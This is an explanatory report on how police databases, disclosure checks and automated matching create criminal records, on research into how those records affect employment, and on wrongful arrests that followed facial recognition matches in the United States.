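# Automated decisions in policing that affect criminal records and employment

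## How police decisions become records that employers see

A criminal record is an official entry that links a named person to an arrest, a charge or an offence. Police forces, courts and record agencies now use software to help identify suspects, issue penalties, score offenders, draft case files and search records for employers. Some of these uses amount to solely automated decisions, which have no meaningful human involvement. Others lead to AI-influenced decisions, which a person formally makes after seeing a system's output, such as a match, score, summary or draft. Either kind of decision can give someone a criminal record or lose them a job, because many employers run a background check (a search of criminal records) before they hire.

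### From the stop to the job application

In an invented but ordinary case in England, the police receive a report of a fight outside a bar. An officer stops a 24-year-old man nearby, searches him for a weapon and finds nothing. The officer alone decides to search him and writes a stop-and-search record, which stays with the local force. Forces usually review such records after 6 to 10 years, according to the law firm JD Spicer, but may keep them longer for intelligence purposes.

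A witness then points the man out, and the officer arrests him on suspicion of assault. At the station, staff take his fingerprints, a DNA sample and a photograph. They also create an entry on the Police National Computer (PNC), the national database of arrests, charges and court outcomes, which dates from 1974. The case now counts as "under investigation". The police then charge him with common assault, and the case becomes an "impending prosecution". Police can make the charging decision themselves for a minor offence, but a public prosecutor makes it in more serious cases. Some months later the witness fails to come to court, the magistrates acquit the man, and somebody has to enter the acquittal on the PNC.

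The acquittal does not remove the entry. Under *Guidance* (Mullins, 2023), the deletion rules that the National Police Chiefs' Council issues to forces, the police must delete the fingerprints and DNA profile of a person like this one, who has no earlier convictions and was acquitted of a minor charge. But the arrest, the charge and the acquittal remain on the PNC as "event history" until he turns 100.

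Two years later, he applies to a school for a job as a teaching assistant. The school requests an enhanced check from the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), the public body that issues criminal record certificates in England and Wales. The DBS finds no conviction or caution on the PNC, but it must also ask the chief officer of the relevant police force whether the force holds anything else that belongs on the certificate. The chief officer decides whether the certificate will mention the assault charge. Even a minor record can count against him when the school decides whether to hire him.

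### Types of record and who may see them

If the man had admitted the assault, the police could have ended the case without a trial by giving him a caution, a formal warning that goes on the PNC. Cautions and diversion programmes are examples of out-of-court disposals, which are police or prosecution outcomes that avoid a trial. A conviction requires a court. The man in the example has a non-conviction record, which is an entry for an arrest, charge or allegation that did not end in a conviction.

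Police intelligence consists of reports, suspicions and allegations that may never have led to an arrest. Forces keep it on their own systems and share it through the Police National Database, which is separate from the PNC. In a written answer to Parliament in October 2025, the policing minister Sarah Jones said that the database covers 6.3 billion searchable records from 198 systems and that users search it about 1.3 million times a month (Jones, 2025, *Police National Database*). The PNC, by comparison, held about 14.1 million records on people in September 2024.

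Ordinary employers cannot search either database. They see a certificate, and its contents depend on the job. The table combines definitions from the Disclosure and Barring Service's *DBS checks* guidance with figures from the Home Office's *The Independent Review of the Disclosure and Barring Regime* (2023), by the former chief constable Simon Bailey.

| Check | What it shows | Who can be checked | Issued in 2020/21 |
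|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Unspent convictions and conditional cautions | Anyone aged 16 or over, for any role | 2.2 million |
| Standard | Spent and unspent convictions and adult cautions, after filtering | Certain positions of trust, such as solicitors and accountants | 343,000 |
| Enhanced | The same, plus police information that passes a legal test | People working with children or vulnerable adults, and some other sensitive roles | 168,000 |
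| Enhanced with barred lists | The same, plus any barring | People in "regulated activity", such as most teaching and personal care, and taxi drivers | 3 million |

A conviction is "spent" when the rehabilitation period set by law for the sentence has ended. The person can then usually leave the conviction out of a job application. Barring is a legal ban on working with children or vulnerable adults. More than half of the certificates in the table were enhanced, so the police had the power to add further information to most of them.

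Filtering removes some old and minor matters from standard and enhanced certificates. According to the House of Commons Library, these certificates always show convictions and adult cautions for offences on a list that Parliament has approved, as well as any conviction that led to custody. They show other adult convictions for 11 years, other adult cautions for 6 years and other youth convictions for 5.5 years. Youth cautions never appear automatically.

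The United States has no single equivalent of the DBS. Each state runs a central repository, a database of arrests and their outcomes with fingerprints attached, and the FBI maintains an index showing which states hold a record on a person. *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022* (Goggins and DeBacco, 2024) counted 116.4 million subjects in the state files, though one person can appear in several states and some have died. In 2022 the repositories processed 24.0 million sets of fingerprints, of which 15.5 million were for licensing, employment and regulation, nearly twice as many as for criminal justice.

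Access also depends on which state requests the record. Under a compact that 35 states had ratified by July 2023, the law of the state requesting a record for a job or licence governs its use, rather than the law of the state that made it, unless the record is sealed. Employers in one state can therefore see an arrest record that employers in the state that made it cannot. Some states also offer a service called "rap back", in which they keep a worker's fingerprints after the background check and notify the employer if the police later arrest that worker. The employer then learns of the arrest before any court has considered it.

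### The power to disclose what no court has proved

In the example, the chief officer decides whether the information goes on the man's certificate. Under the Police Act 1997, the chief officer must reasonably believe that the information is relevant to the type of work, and must also think that it ought to be on the certificate. The Home Office's *Statutory disclosure guidance* (2024) explains that information does not meet the first condition just because it could conceivably turn out to be relevant. The second condition requires disclosure to be proportionate, so the chief officer weighs the seriousness, age and credibility of the information against the applicant's private life, including the effect on their job prospects.

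The guidance sets a fairly low standard for credibility. The police need only conclude that an allegation has some substance and that it is reasonable to believe it may be true. They can disclose a less credible allegation if it is serious or recent enough. An acquittal does not rule out disclosure, because it shows only that the court was not satisfied of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The chief officer can also use this route to put a filtered old caution back on the certificate, giving reasons.

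The chief officer should let the applicant respond before the certificate is issued, unless the case for disclosure is beyond doubt. The force must record its reasons and the names of those responsible, and an applicant can dispute the result before an Independent Monitor. Detention under the Mental Health Act is unlikely to justify disclosure by itself. But the police begin assessing credibility with the source of the information and do not have to investigate again. A mistake that entered the file at the time of the arrest can go uncorrected at this stage if the file looks sound.

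The argument for such a low bar is that it protects the public. In a 2019 judgment that Bailey's review quotes, Lord Sumption described two competing public interests: rehabilitating offenders, who often need work to return to a law-abiding life, and protecting the public from people whose past suggests an unacceptable risk in certain jobs. That argument is about offenders and applies less well to a person whom no court has convicted, because that person may have nothing to be rehabilitated from.

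### Why an entry outlasts the decision behind it

Police policy is to keep Police National Computer (PNC) records until the subject's hundredth birthday. In 2021 the High Court ruled against three women who challenged this. According to the law firm Saunders, the women had been groomed into sex work as teenagers and had convictions for soliciting. People can apply to have cautions and non-conviction records deleted, but not court convictions. They might apply because it turned out that there was no crime, or because they have a proven alibi. The chief officer of the force that owns the record decides, and should agree only in exceptional circumstances.

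The second reason is that police records are copied. Mullins's rules cover the PNC and the national DNA and fingerprint databases. They do not cover local police files or the Police National Database, which consists of copies of those files, according to a Home Office (2020) privacy assessment. A successful application can therefore remove an arrest from one database but leave it in another.

The Law Enforcement Data Service (LEDS) is replacing the PNC, and both systems hold copies of the data during the changeover. According to the Home Office's *LEDS Data Protection Impact Assessment*, published in June 2026, an estimated 39 interfaces and data extracts also have to move to LEDS. Some outside organisations receive extracts only at agreed intervals, so a correction may not reach them until the next extract. The assessment identifies a risk that the two systems will fall out of step and that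 users will make "adverse decisions" based on outdated data. It rates the likelihood as remote and the harm as severe. Delays are prolonging this risk. The PNC was originally due to be replaced by 2020, but the French technology site Clubic, in *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système*, reported in November 2026 that the government now expects to switch it off between late 2027 and early 2028.

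Police records can also lack the outcome of a case. ACRO, the national police unit that manages criminal record information, issues its own police certificates, which embassies and other organisations ask for. Under its *ACRO Step-down Model* (2018, revised January 2026), an acquittal drops off these certificates as soon as somebody enters it on the database, but an impending prosecution never does. If nobody enters the acquittal of the man in the example, his certificate will show him as awaiting trial, however long ago the trial took place. Mullins acknowledges that some old "impending" entries are records that a force never updated. ACRO queries the impending entries it comes across that are more than six months old.

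Goggins and DeBacco found that U.S. states had, on average, a final outcome on file for 73% of the arrests in their databases, and for 65% of those from the past five years. States differed widely, with 94% in New York and 17% in Mississippi. The average probably overstates how complete the records are, because most states count an arrest as complete once any outcome is attached to it, even if other charges from the same arrest remain open. Twenty-seven states had a combined backlog of more than 4.2 million court outcomes to enter, and 22 states could not link a tenth or more of the outcomes they received to a specific arrest. An employer who sees an arrest with no outcome cannot tell whether the case was dropped or is still pending.

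Officials lose control of an entry once it is published. The media may report a conviction, as the charity Unlock notes in *Understanding your criminal record in brief*. American states sealed nearly 1.2 million records in 2022. Sealing hides a record from most background checks without necessarily destroying it, but it does not remove news stories that a recruiter can find by searching for the applicant's name.

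### Three degrees of delegation

Software can take over part or all of a decision along this route. In many fingerprint checks in the United States, the decision about whether a record belongs to a person is solely automated. This is called "lights-out" processing. A local agency sends a set of prints to the repository, a computer compares them with those on file, and the repository returns an identity, often with a criminal history, without human intervention.

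In a middle arrangement, the system proposes an action and a person approves it. LEDS handles records of stolen and found property this way. Six weeks before an entry is due for deletion, the system notifies the force that owns it, and staff can review the entry and extend its life by a year. If nobody responds, the system deletes the entry. Treating silence as approval is suitable for a record of a lost bicycle, but it would be a much weaker safeguard if the system were proposing to charge somebody.

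Some systems only supply information, and a person makes the decision. For an enhanced certificate, for example, a search of police databases might bring up an old assault charge. The chief officer, or a trained delegate, must then apply the legal test to decide whether to disclose it, and write down the reasons.

These labels describe how a process is designed, which can differ from how it works in practice. Full human review means that a person with the authority, time and information to change the result checks it, before or after it takes effect. A clerk who approves several hundred proposals an hour does not have time to do this. Even reviewers who have time may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. A process that involves a person may therefore still be a solely automated decision in substance, and the law has its own tests for when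 human involvement is real.

### False positives and false negatives

A system that searches or classifies can make two kinds of error, however much of the decision is delegated to it. A false positive wrongly marks a person, for example as a suspect, an offender or the owner of a record. A false negative misses a person or record that the system should have found.

Most such systems score how closely two things match and report a match when the score passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency searches for the criminal records of 100,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 have one. With a low threshold that accepts a similar name and a nearby date of birth, the search finds 1,900 of these records and misses 100. It also attaches a stranger's record to 490 of the 98,000 applicants who have none. If the agency raises the threshold, the false positives fall to 98, but the search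 misses 300 real records, because some true matches contain misspellings or old surnames and score no higher than coincidental ones. As long as the scores of true and false matches overlap, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

The example also shows why a low error rate can mislead. At the low threshold, the search wrongly reports a match for just 0.5% of the people without a record. But people without a record so outnumber those with one that these 490 false matches make up about a fifth of all the matches reported.

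An applicant can lose a job because of a false positive, while a false negative may put a dangerous person in charge of a child. Choosing the threshold therefore means choosing between Lord Sumption's two interests, even when an engineer does it and regards it as a technical setting. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence. Goggins and DeBacco describe identification by name and date of birth as unreliable, because different people can share them, and reserve the term "positive identification" for fingerprints and other biometrics. Fingerprints separate true matches from false ones far more reliably, although they cannot show whether the arrest behind the record was justified.

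## What a criminal record does to a person's job prospects

People with criminal records are less likely to work than people without them, but that comparison alone cannot show how much of the gap the record causes. Heavy drug use, for instance, can lead to an arrest and can also keep someone out of work even without a record. *Understanding Criminal Record Penalties in the Labor Market*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, attributes most of the earnings gap between American workers with and without a record to differences that existed before the record. Even among workers with similar earning potential, however, those with a record were substantially less likely to have a job. To estimate the record's own effect, researchers either invent job applicants who differ only in their records or compare real defendants whose cases ended differently by chance.

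### Experiments with matched applicants

Pager (2003), in *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, sent four 23-year-old college students to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, in the second half of 2001. One pair was white and applied to 150 employers, and the other was Black and applied to a different 200. The men in each pair were similar in looks and manner and reported equivalent schooling and work experience. In each pair, one man reported, usually on the application form, that he had served 18 months in prison for possessing cocaine with intent to distribute it. The two men applied to each employer a day apart. They swapped roles every week so that if one was more charming, this would not bias the comparison.

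Pager counted a callback when an employer phoned to take the application further or offered the job on the spot. White applicants got callbacks from 34% of employers when they reported no record and from 17% when they reported one. For Black applicants, the rates were 14% and 5%. Black applicants with no record were therefore no more likely to get a callback than white applicants who said they were just out of prison.

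The experiment measures only the first stage of hiring and leaves out jobs that the law closes to many people with convictions, such as health care and work with children. It therefore does not capture the full effect of a conviction on job prospects.

Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, ran a much larger experiment with fictitious applicants. They submitted about 15,000 online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City and randomly assigned felony convictions to the applicants. (In American law, felonies are more serious offences than misdemeanors.) When employers' forms asked about convictions, applicants with a felony conviction got callbacks 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.6% for applicants without one. In the published version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), applicants without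 a record were 63% more likely to get a callback from these employers.

Both places introduced "ban the box" laws during the experiment. These laws forbid employers to ask about convictions on the first application form, though employers can still run a background check later. Employers that removed the question could no longer reject people at that stage for a conviction, but the advantage of white applicants over similar Black applicants at those employers grew from 7% to 43%. According to the published version, the most likely explanation is that employers used race to guess who had a conviction, and overestimated the real difference in conviction rates. Some of the harm therefore shifted to Black applicants who had no record.

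The evidence conflicts on whether a record also hurts Black applicants more than white ones. In Milwaukee, a record reduced Black applicants' callbacks by a larger proportion, but the difference was not statistically significant across the full sample. *Sequencing Disadvantage* (Pager 2009) reported a robust interaction between race and record in a later experiment in New York City, while Agan and Starr found no significant interaction.

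Most people leave a police station with a much less serious record than a prison term. *The Edge of Stigma* (Uggen, Vuolo and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of one of the least serious, a single arrest for disorderly conduct that did not lead to a conviction. The researchers sent matched pairs of young men to apply for 300 entry-level jobs, and the man who reported the arrest got a callback about 4 percentage points less often. According to a summary by the Reentry Resource Center (2015) in New York, the fieldwork took place in Minnesota in 2007 and 2008, and the gap was similar for Black and white applicants. The researchers then interviewed some of the employers. Many considered how serious and how recent the incident was, and they presumed applicants innocent, so an arrest left them uncertain in a way that a conviction would not. Managers also had more freedom to overlook an arrest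 than a conviction.

Even an acquittal can hurt a person's job prospects. Pager describes a 1962 study by Schwartz and Skolnick, who sent employers four versions of the same application for an unskilled hotel job. In the first, the applicant had been convicted of assault. In the second, he had been tried for assault and acquitted. The third added a letter from the judge that confirmed the acquittal and stressed the presumption of innocence, and in the fourth he had no record. Employers were less likely to consider any of the three applicants who had been to court, even the one with the letter, than the one with no record. The study is old and covers only one kind of job, but it is the closest match to the case of the acquitted man who applied to the school.

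None of the applicants in these experiments had committed the offence on his application, so employers were reacting to the entry itself. The results therefore apply to a false record as much as to a true one, provided that the employer sees and believes it. A person with a false record may even fare worse, because someone who does not know about the entry will truthfully say there is nothing to disclose, and the background check will then make that answer look like a lie. Employers may not investigate further. Of the 350 employers in Milwaukee, only four checked an applicant's references.

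### Losses that begin before a verdict

Some of the damage comes well before a court decides the case. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, linked criminal records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Bexar County, Texas, to federal tax data. Formal employment fell sharply at the time of a charge and stayed lower afterwards. This happened for both misdemeanors and felonies, whether or not the person was ever convicted.

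The charge may not have caused all of this fall. A job loss, a breakup or a relapse into addiction around the same time could have led to both the charge and the unemployment. But a survey of hiring professionals for the same project suggests that the charge contributes. They reported that they would be markedly less likely to hire someone with a drug or theft charge, even one that ended without a conviction. Of the 806 people surveyed, 68% said their firm ran criminal background checks, according to the study's 2025 appendix.

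Court proceedings also take time away from work. Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2021), in *Misdemeanor Prosecution and Recidivism*, report that prosecuted nonviolent misdemeanor cases in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, took an average of 185 days to resolve. During that time, a defendant may miss shifts for hearings, and many background checks will show the pending charge.

Uggen and colleagues note that landlords also consult criminal databases. A person who loses their home may find it harder to keep a job. Parents can also lose time with their children. Family courts in England apply the civil standard of proof, so they can act on an allegation that no criminal court has yet tried. The employment studies do not measure either of these losses. A wrongly accused person can suffer them just as a guilty person can, because nobody has yet established whether they are guilty.

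### Defendants whose cases differed by chance

Experiments with fictitious job applicants can measure callbacks but can't follow anyone for ten years. To study long-term effects, researchers need to compare real defendants who were alike except that some avoided a record. Courts and prosecutors normally show leniency to the people they think least likely to reoffend, so a simple comparison would mistake existing differences between the groups for effects of leniency.

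Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2021), in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, avoided this problem by studying two abrupt changes in Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston. Under diversion there, a defendant usually admitted guilt and served probation, and the court then dismissed the case without entering a conviction. On 1 September 1994, a change in state law made prosecutors reluctant to offer diversion for certain minor drug and property felonies, and the diversion rate for those charges fell by 24 percentage points. In November 2007, voters narrowly and unexpectedly refused to fund a new jail. The county's courts, which critics blamed for overcrowding the existing jail, promptly raised the diversion rate for low-risk, first-time felony defendants by 18 percentage points.

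People whose cases fell just before and just after each date had similar ages, backgrounds and histories. The researchers compared later outcomes on either side of the date and divided the difference by the change in the diversion rate to get the effect per person whose treatment changed. For example, an effect of 18 points per person corresponds to a difference of only about 4 points between the full groups before and after the 1994 reform. This calculation is valid only if nothing else changed for these defendants at the same time. Later convictions and employment did not change for other felony defendants in the county, whose diversion rates had stayed the same.

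Over ten years, diversion reduced the chance of a new conviction by about 45% and the number of new convictions by about 75%, with similar results for the 1994 and 2007 defendants. Among the 1994 defendants, it also raised the employment rate by 18 percentage points, or roughly half, and total earnings by $85,365, or 93%. The estimates for the 2007 defendants were 15 points and $41,437, but they were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel suggest that one reason diversion might have protected the later group less is that from 2004 anyone could search an improved state database online for a small fee, and official background checks covered people who had pleaded guilty and received diversion.

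There is good evidence that the conviction itself did much of the harm. Defendants who missed out on diversion after the 1994 reform mostly received probation anyway, so their punishment was much the same as that of diverted defendants. The gains in employment were larger in industries that hire few people with felony convictions, such as retail, finance and health care. The researchers could not reproduce the results among repeat offenders, who already had a felony record. Fear of punishment is a less likely explanation. Diverted defendants who broke the terms of probation faced punishment for the original offence, but completed agreements lasted less than three years on average, and the benefits in the 1994 group were still growing after twenty.

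Most of these defendants had admitted guilt. The fall in reoffending is therefore of little relevance to a person recorded in error, who had not offended in the first place, and part of the gain in earnings may have come from staying out of further trouble. The finding about industries applies better to such a person, since a retailer or hospital that rejects people with felony convictions will also reject someone whose conviction is a mistake.

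The Massachusetts study, *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021), relies on the fact that defendants were matched with prosecutors more or less at random. The assistant district attorney working in the courtroom on the day of a defendant's first hearing decided whether to drop the case, and some were more lenient than others. A different prosecutor took over any case that continued, so the effect of the first decision was not mixed up with that of lenient treatment later. The study covers 67,553 nonviolent cases, of which prosecutors dropped 21% at the first hearing.

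The results apply to borderline defendants, whom a lenient prosecutor would let go but a strict one would prosecute. For them, dropping the case reduced the likelihood of a new criminal complaint within two years by 53% and the number of new complaints by 60%. The effect was largest for people with no previous record. When the county later adopted a general presumption against prosecuting a list of such offences, subsequent complaints fell again and reported crime did not appear to rise.

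The study measures later contact with the criminal justice system, not work or pay, and it cannot separate the effect of the record from the other effects of prosecution. Dropping a case ended it that day instead of after six months, removed the risk of conviction, which followed in 26% of prosecuted cases, and lowered the chance that the complaint would appear in the statewide records system by 55 percentage points. Any of these could have helped the defendants. About three-quarters of the prosecuted cases ended without a conviction, so this was not a study of proven offenders. Some of those defendants may have been innocent, though nobody knows how many.

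### What happens when a record is removed

Removing a criminal record can improve a person's job prospects. In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, Prescott and Starr (2020) studied people in Michigan who had applied for expungement, a court order that takes a conviction off the public record. Within a year of expungement, their wages were more than 22% higher than expected from their earlier wage trend. Most of the increase came from unemployed people finding jobs, and from people with very little work finding steadier or better-paid work. They also had extremely low rates of later crime.

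Agan, Garin and colleagues found a very different result when they studied records that were removed automatically. For jobs paying less than $75,000 a year, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act bars background check companies from reporting a charge that did not lead to a conviction once it is seven years old. People with only such charges on their records therefore had a clean report from a known date. Maryland applies a similar limit to convictions. Pennsylvania's Clean Slate Law of 2018 sealed non-conviction records, and the researchers compared people whose records were sealed in the first round with people who missed it because they owed fines or fees.

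None of the three policies detectably improved average employment. The seven-year rule, at least, did remove records from background check reports. Data from one large background check company, covering more than 11 million charges, contained no non-convictions older than seven years. Studies of similar changes in New Zealand and Massachusetts also found no gain in employment.

Part of the disagreement is probably due to differences in who applies. Few eligible people petition for expungement, and those who do may have just decided to look for work. Comparing petitioners with their own past accounts for a long-running upward trend, but not for extra effort that begins around the time they petition. A California reform that let courts reduce some old felonies to misdemeanors gave researchers a way to test this. Some people requested the reduction, while public defenders obtained it for many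 others who hadn't asked, in an almost random order.

Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, found higher employment among people who had probably petitioned to have a felony reduced to a misdemeanor, but no benefit in the larger group who had not. Notifying some of that larger group about the reduction made no difference. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the study, employment among likely petitioners was already rising before the court reduced their convictions. However, the reform left a misdemeanor on file, so it was a weaker remedy than expungement. A clean record may also help only people who are actively looking for work. A study of petitioners alone cannot show whether they found work because of the cleared record or their own effort.

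Agan, Garin and colleagues suggest a further explanation, which they call scarring. A record may make someone lose a job or keep them out of work with prospects of promotion, and the resulting gap in their work history then puts off employers even after the record is removed. In the one clear exception they found, removing records increased work through online platforms such as ride-sharing apps, although from a very low base. This fits the explanation because these platforms run a background check on everybody but give little weight to work history, so the record had been the main obstacle.

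Scarring, the idea that a record does lasting damage by interrupting a person's career, remains a hypothesis. In Agan and Starr's experiment, a one-year gap in employment had no significant effect on callbacks. That counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, although other research has found that employers call back fewer applicants after longer spells of unemployment. If scarring does occur, it must happen quickly, because in Pennsylvania even people whose charges were only 18 months old when the state sealed them saw no benefit on average. Scarring would also explain why diversion in Texas raised earnings so much when removing a record later does not, since people who were diverted had no conviction to interrupt their careers.

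Supporters of sealing dispute that it fails to help people find work. The Clean Slate Initiative, a campaign group that helped fund the research, points out that it analysed only the part of Pennsylvania's earliest law that covered non-conviction records. This does limit the Pennsylvania result, but the Maryland result concerned convictions and also showed no average gain. Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* (2026) still argues that such laws improve employment and access to housing and occupational licences. Tax data cannot show whether sealing improves access to housing, and an average effect of zero can hide real gains for a minority.

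People with a false entry could be part of that minority, though none of the removal studies follows them separately. Someone with steady work and good references, whose only obstacle is the entry, is more like the platform drivers than like the average person with an old charge. A correction should help such a person more, if it comes before the job is gone.

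## Face matching and wrongful arrest

Facial recognition software can lead police to arrest the wrong person, who may then end up with a criminal record. Police often have a security camera picture of a suspect but no name, so they search for the face in a large collection of photographs, which is called a one-to-many search. This is much harder than unlocking a phone, where the software compares a face only with the owner's.

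A person normally decides what to do with the result of a face search, so any arrest that follows is a human decision influenced by AI. Even so, several innocent people have spent months in jail because officers accepted a false match, and sometimes witnesses and judges accepted it too.

### From a picture to an arrest warrant

ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is bringing for a wrongly arrested man, describes how a face-matching search works. An officer submits a picture of the unknown person, called the "probe image". The software finds the face and converts its features into a set of numbers called a template. It compares this template with the template of every photograph in the collection it is searching, called the gallery, and gives each pair a similarity score.

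FACES, a face-matching system run by the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and at least 196 agencies could use it. It includes driving licence photographs as well as mugshots, so people without a police record can appear in the results.

The software returns a candidate list of the most similar faces, which may contain dozens or even hundreds of people. An officer or analyst looks through the list and picks one candidate, or none. The investigator may then show a witness a line-up containing that candidate's photograph alongside photographs of people known to be innocent. The investigator then asks a judge for an arrest warrant, which in the United States requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. The judge may see only that candidate's name and score, without any information about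 the other candidates.

The accuracy of a face match depends heavily on the probe image. Most gallery photographs show a person facing the camera in good light, but a security camera may capture the suspect from above, in shadow and half turned away, which leaves the software with less to compare.

### What an "85% match" means

A similarity score measures how close two templates are, on a scale chosen by the developer. Some systems show it as a percentage and others as a number up to 1,000. An 85% match does not mean an 85% chance that the two pictures show the same person. If the culprit is not in the gallery, that chance is zero for every candidate, whatever the scores. News reports have confused the two by describing such scores as "85% accuracy" or "93 percent confidence".

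A larger gallery also produces more false matches. Suppose a gallery holds photographs of ten million different people, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. If the culprit is not in the gallery, all ten million comparisons are between strangers, and the search will return about ten innocent candidates. The chance that it returns nobody is less than one in 10,000. With a gallery of 1,000 wanted people, the same software would return an innocent candidate in about one search in 1,000.

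If the culprit is in the large gallery and the software finds him, the list will contain about eleven people, ten of them innocent. The ranking helps, since the culprit will often be ranked first if the picture is clear. But the officer does not know whether the culprit is in the gallery, and the software will rank someone first even if he is not.

A stricter threshold would shorten the list. If the software wrongly matched strangers only once in 100 million comparisons, a search for a culprit who is not in the database would return an innocent candidate about one time in ten. But a stricter threshold would also miss more real culprits, especially in poor pictures. Some systems can return a fixed number of the closest faces, however weak the resemblance. With that setting, a search for someone who is not in the database always returns innocent candidates.

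Even a correct match only identifies the person in the picture. It does not show that the person committed the crime, and the police confused the two in the case of Angela Lipps.

### Angela Lipps and the forged ID

In April and May 2025, a woman with forged identity documents took tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a forged ID through Clearview AI's software, which searches pictures collected from the internet. The search returned a social media picture of Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

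West Fargo passed the lead to the Fargo police. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures, which showed the woman who took the money. A fraudster can put anybody's photograph on a forged ID, so the match could have correctly identified the person in the photograph without identifying the thief.

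Thubron's *Grandmother spent six months in jail after AI facial recognition misidentified her* reports that a Fargo police investigator checked the facial recognition result by comparing the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures, and thought that the face, build and hairstyle matched. Lipps says that nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. Her lawsuit alleges that no bank witness identified her, and that her financial transactions would have shown she was in Tennessee if anyone had looked. West Fargo detectives, who had the same lead, decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone.

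US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, and was released on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest. The false match may not explain all of that time, because part of her detention in Tennessee also concerned probation violations in an unrelated matter, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

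Her lawyer cleared her with bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes and depositing Social Security cheques in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. She could not pay her bills from jail, and by the time she got home she had lost her house, her car and her dog.

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, at first said his department had used the right safeguards. A week later, in March 2026, he admitted mistakes and apologised for the damage to the community's trust. He did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Temporary rules now require a unit commander to approve each search and allow only state or federal bodies to run it, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026).

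Lipps sued the city and its detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* summarises their answer, in which they deny that Heck presented the match as a positive identification or that he did no further investigation. They also claim several forms of legal immunity. The city acknowledges that its police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December that the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent Lipps from bringing the same claims again.

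### Line-ups that repeat the match

Many police policies treat a face match as a lead that officers must corroborate. If officers build a line-up around the match, a witness who picks the same person does not independently corroborate it, because a mistaken match makes the witness more likely to pick the wrong person too.

Face-matching software searches for the face most like the culprit's, so if it returns an innocent person, that person will probably look like the culprit. Police then choose the other photographs in the lineup, known as fillers, for their resemblance to that person rather than to the culprit. The innocent person's face is therefore likely to be the closest to the one the witness remembers. A witness who remembers the culprit's face well may even be more likely to pick the innocent person, unless the witness is prepared to say that none of the pictures is right.

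Robert Dillon's case shows how this can happen. Most of what follows comes from his own lawsuit, and no court has yet ruled on it. On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures of the suspect to other agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through FACES. The sergeant reported that Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was a "93% match".

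O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced the suspect was Dillon. In January 2024 another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been busy during the incident but knew the suspect as a regular customer. She said she was 100% sure it was Dillon. Nobody showed any photographs to the girl.

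O'Connell had also asked for a search of automatic licence plate readers, which found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. This was independent evidence, although Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car. When O'Connell applied for a warrant that July, he left out the plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance and the description of the suspect as a regular. The suspect appeared to have ordered his food online, but the police never asked McDonald's for the account or payment details.

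Deputies arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024 and held him overnight. He borrowed money and pledged his truck's title to get out. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the incident, and prosecutors then dropped the case on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

He could not work for about a month of the crab season and fell behind on his rent. It took nearly a year to expunge the arrest from his record, and even then his mugshot remained on private websites, where an employer could have found it. He was self-employed, so he did not have to pass a background check.

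Jacksonville Beach police responded that the State Attorney's Office decides whether a warrant request goes forward. Dillon sued in June 2026 for damages and changes in policy, and no ruling has been reported. Under the department's policy, officers were already supposed to make their own identification and not rely solely on FACES. The policy had no instructions for doing this, so an officer could reasonably have thought that a line-up was enough.

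The police did more checking in the case of Jalil Richardson, from Charlotte, North Carolina, but still identified the wrong man. In April 2025 a man told the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from a stranger in a supermarket car park. Investigators used surveillance footage to search for a face match and got what they called an 85% match to Richardson. The buyer and his brother, who had also been at the sale, then separately picked Richardson from a photo line-up.

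One judge signed a warrant. A second held a full hearing, with Richardson and his lawyer present, and also found probable cause after the buyer identified him again. The sheriff's office cited all of this in its response, reported in Action News Jax's *JSO*, and argued that facial recognition was one tool among several. That is true, but every identification in its statement depended on the resemblance. By the time of the hearing, the buyer had also seen Richardson's photograph and may have been remembering it.

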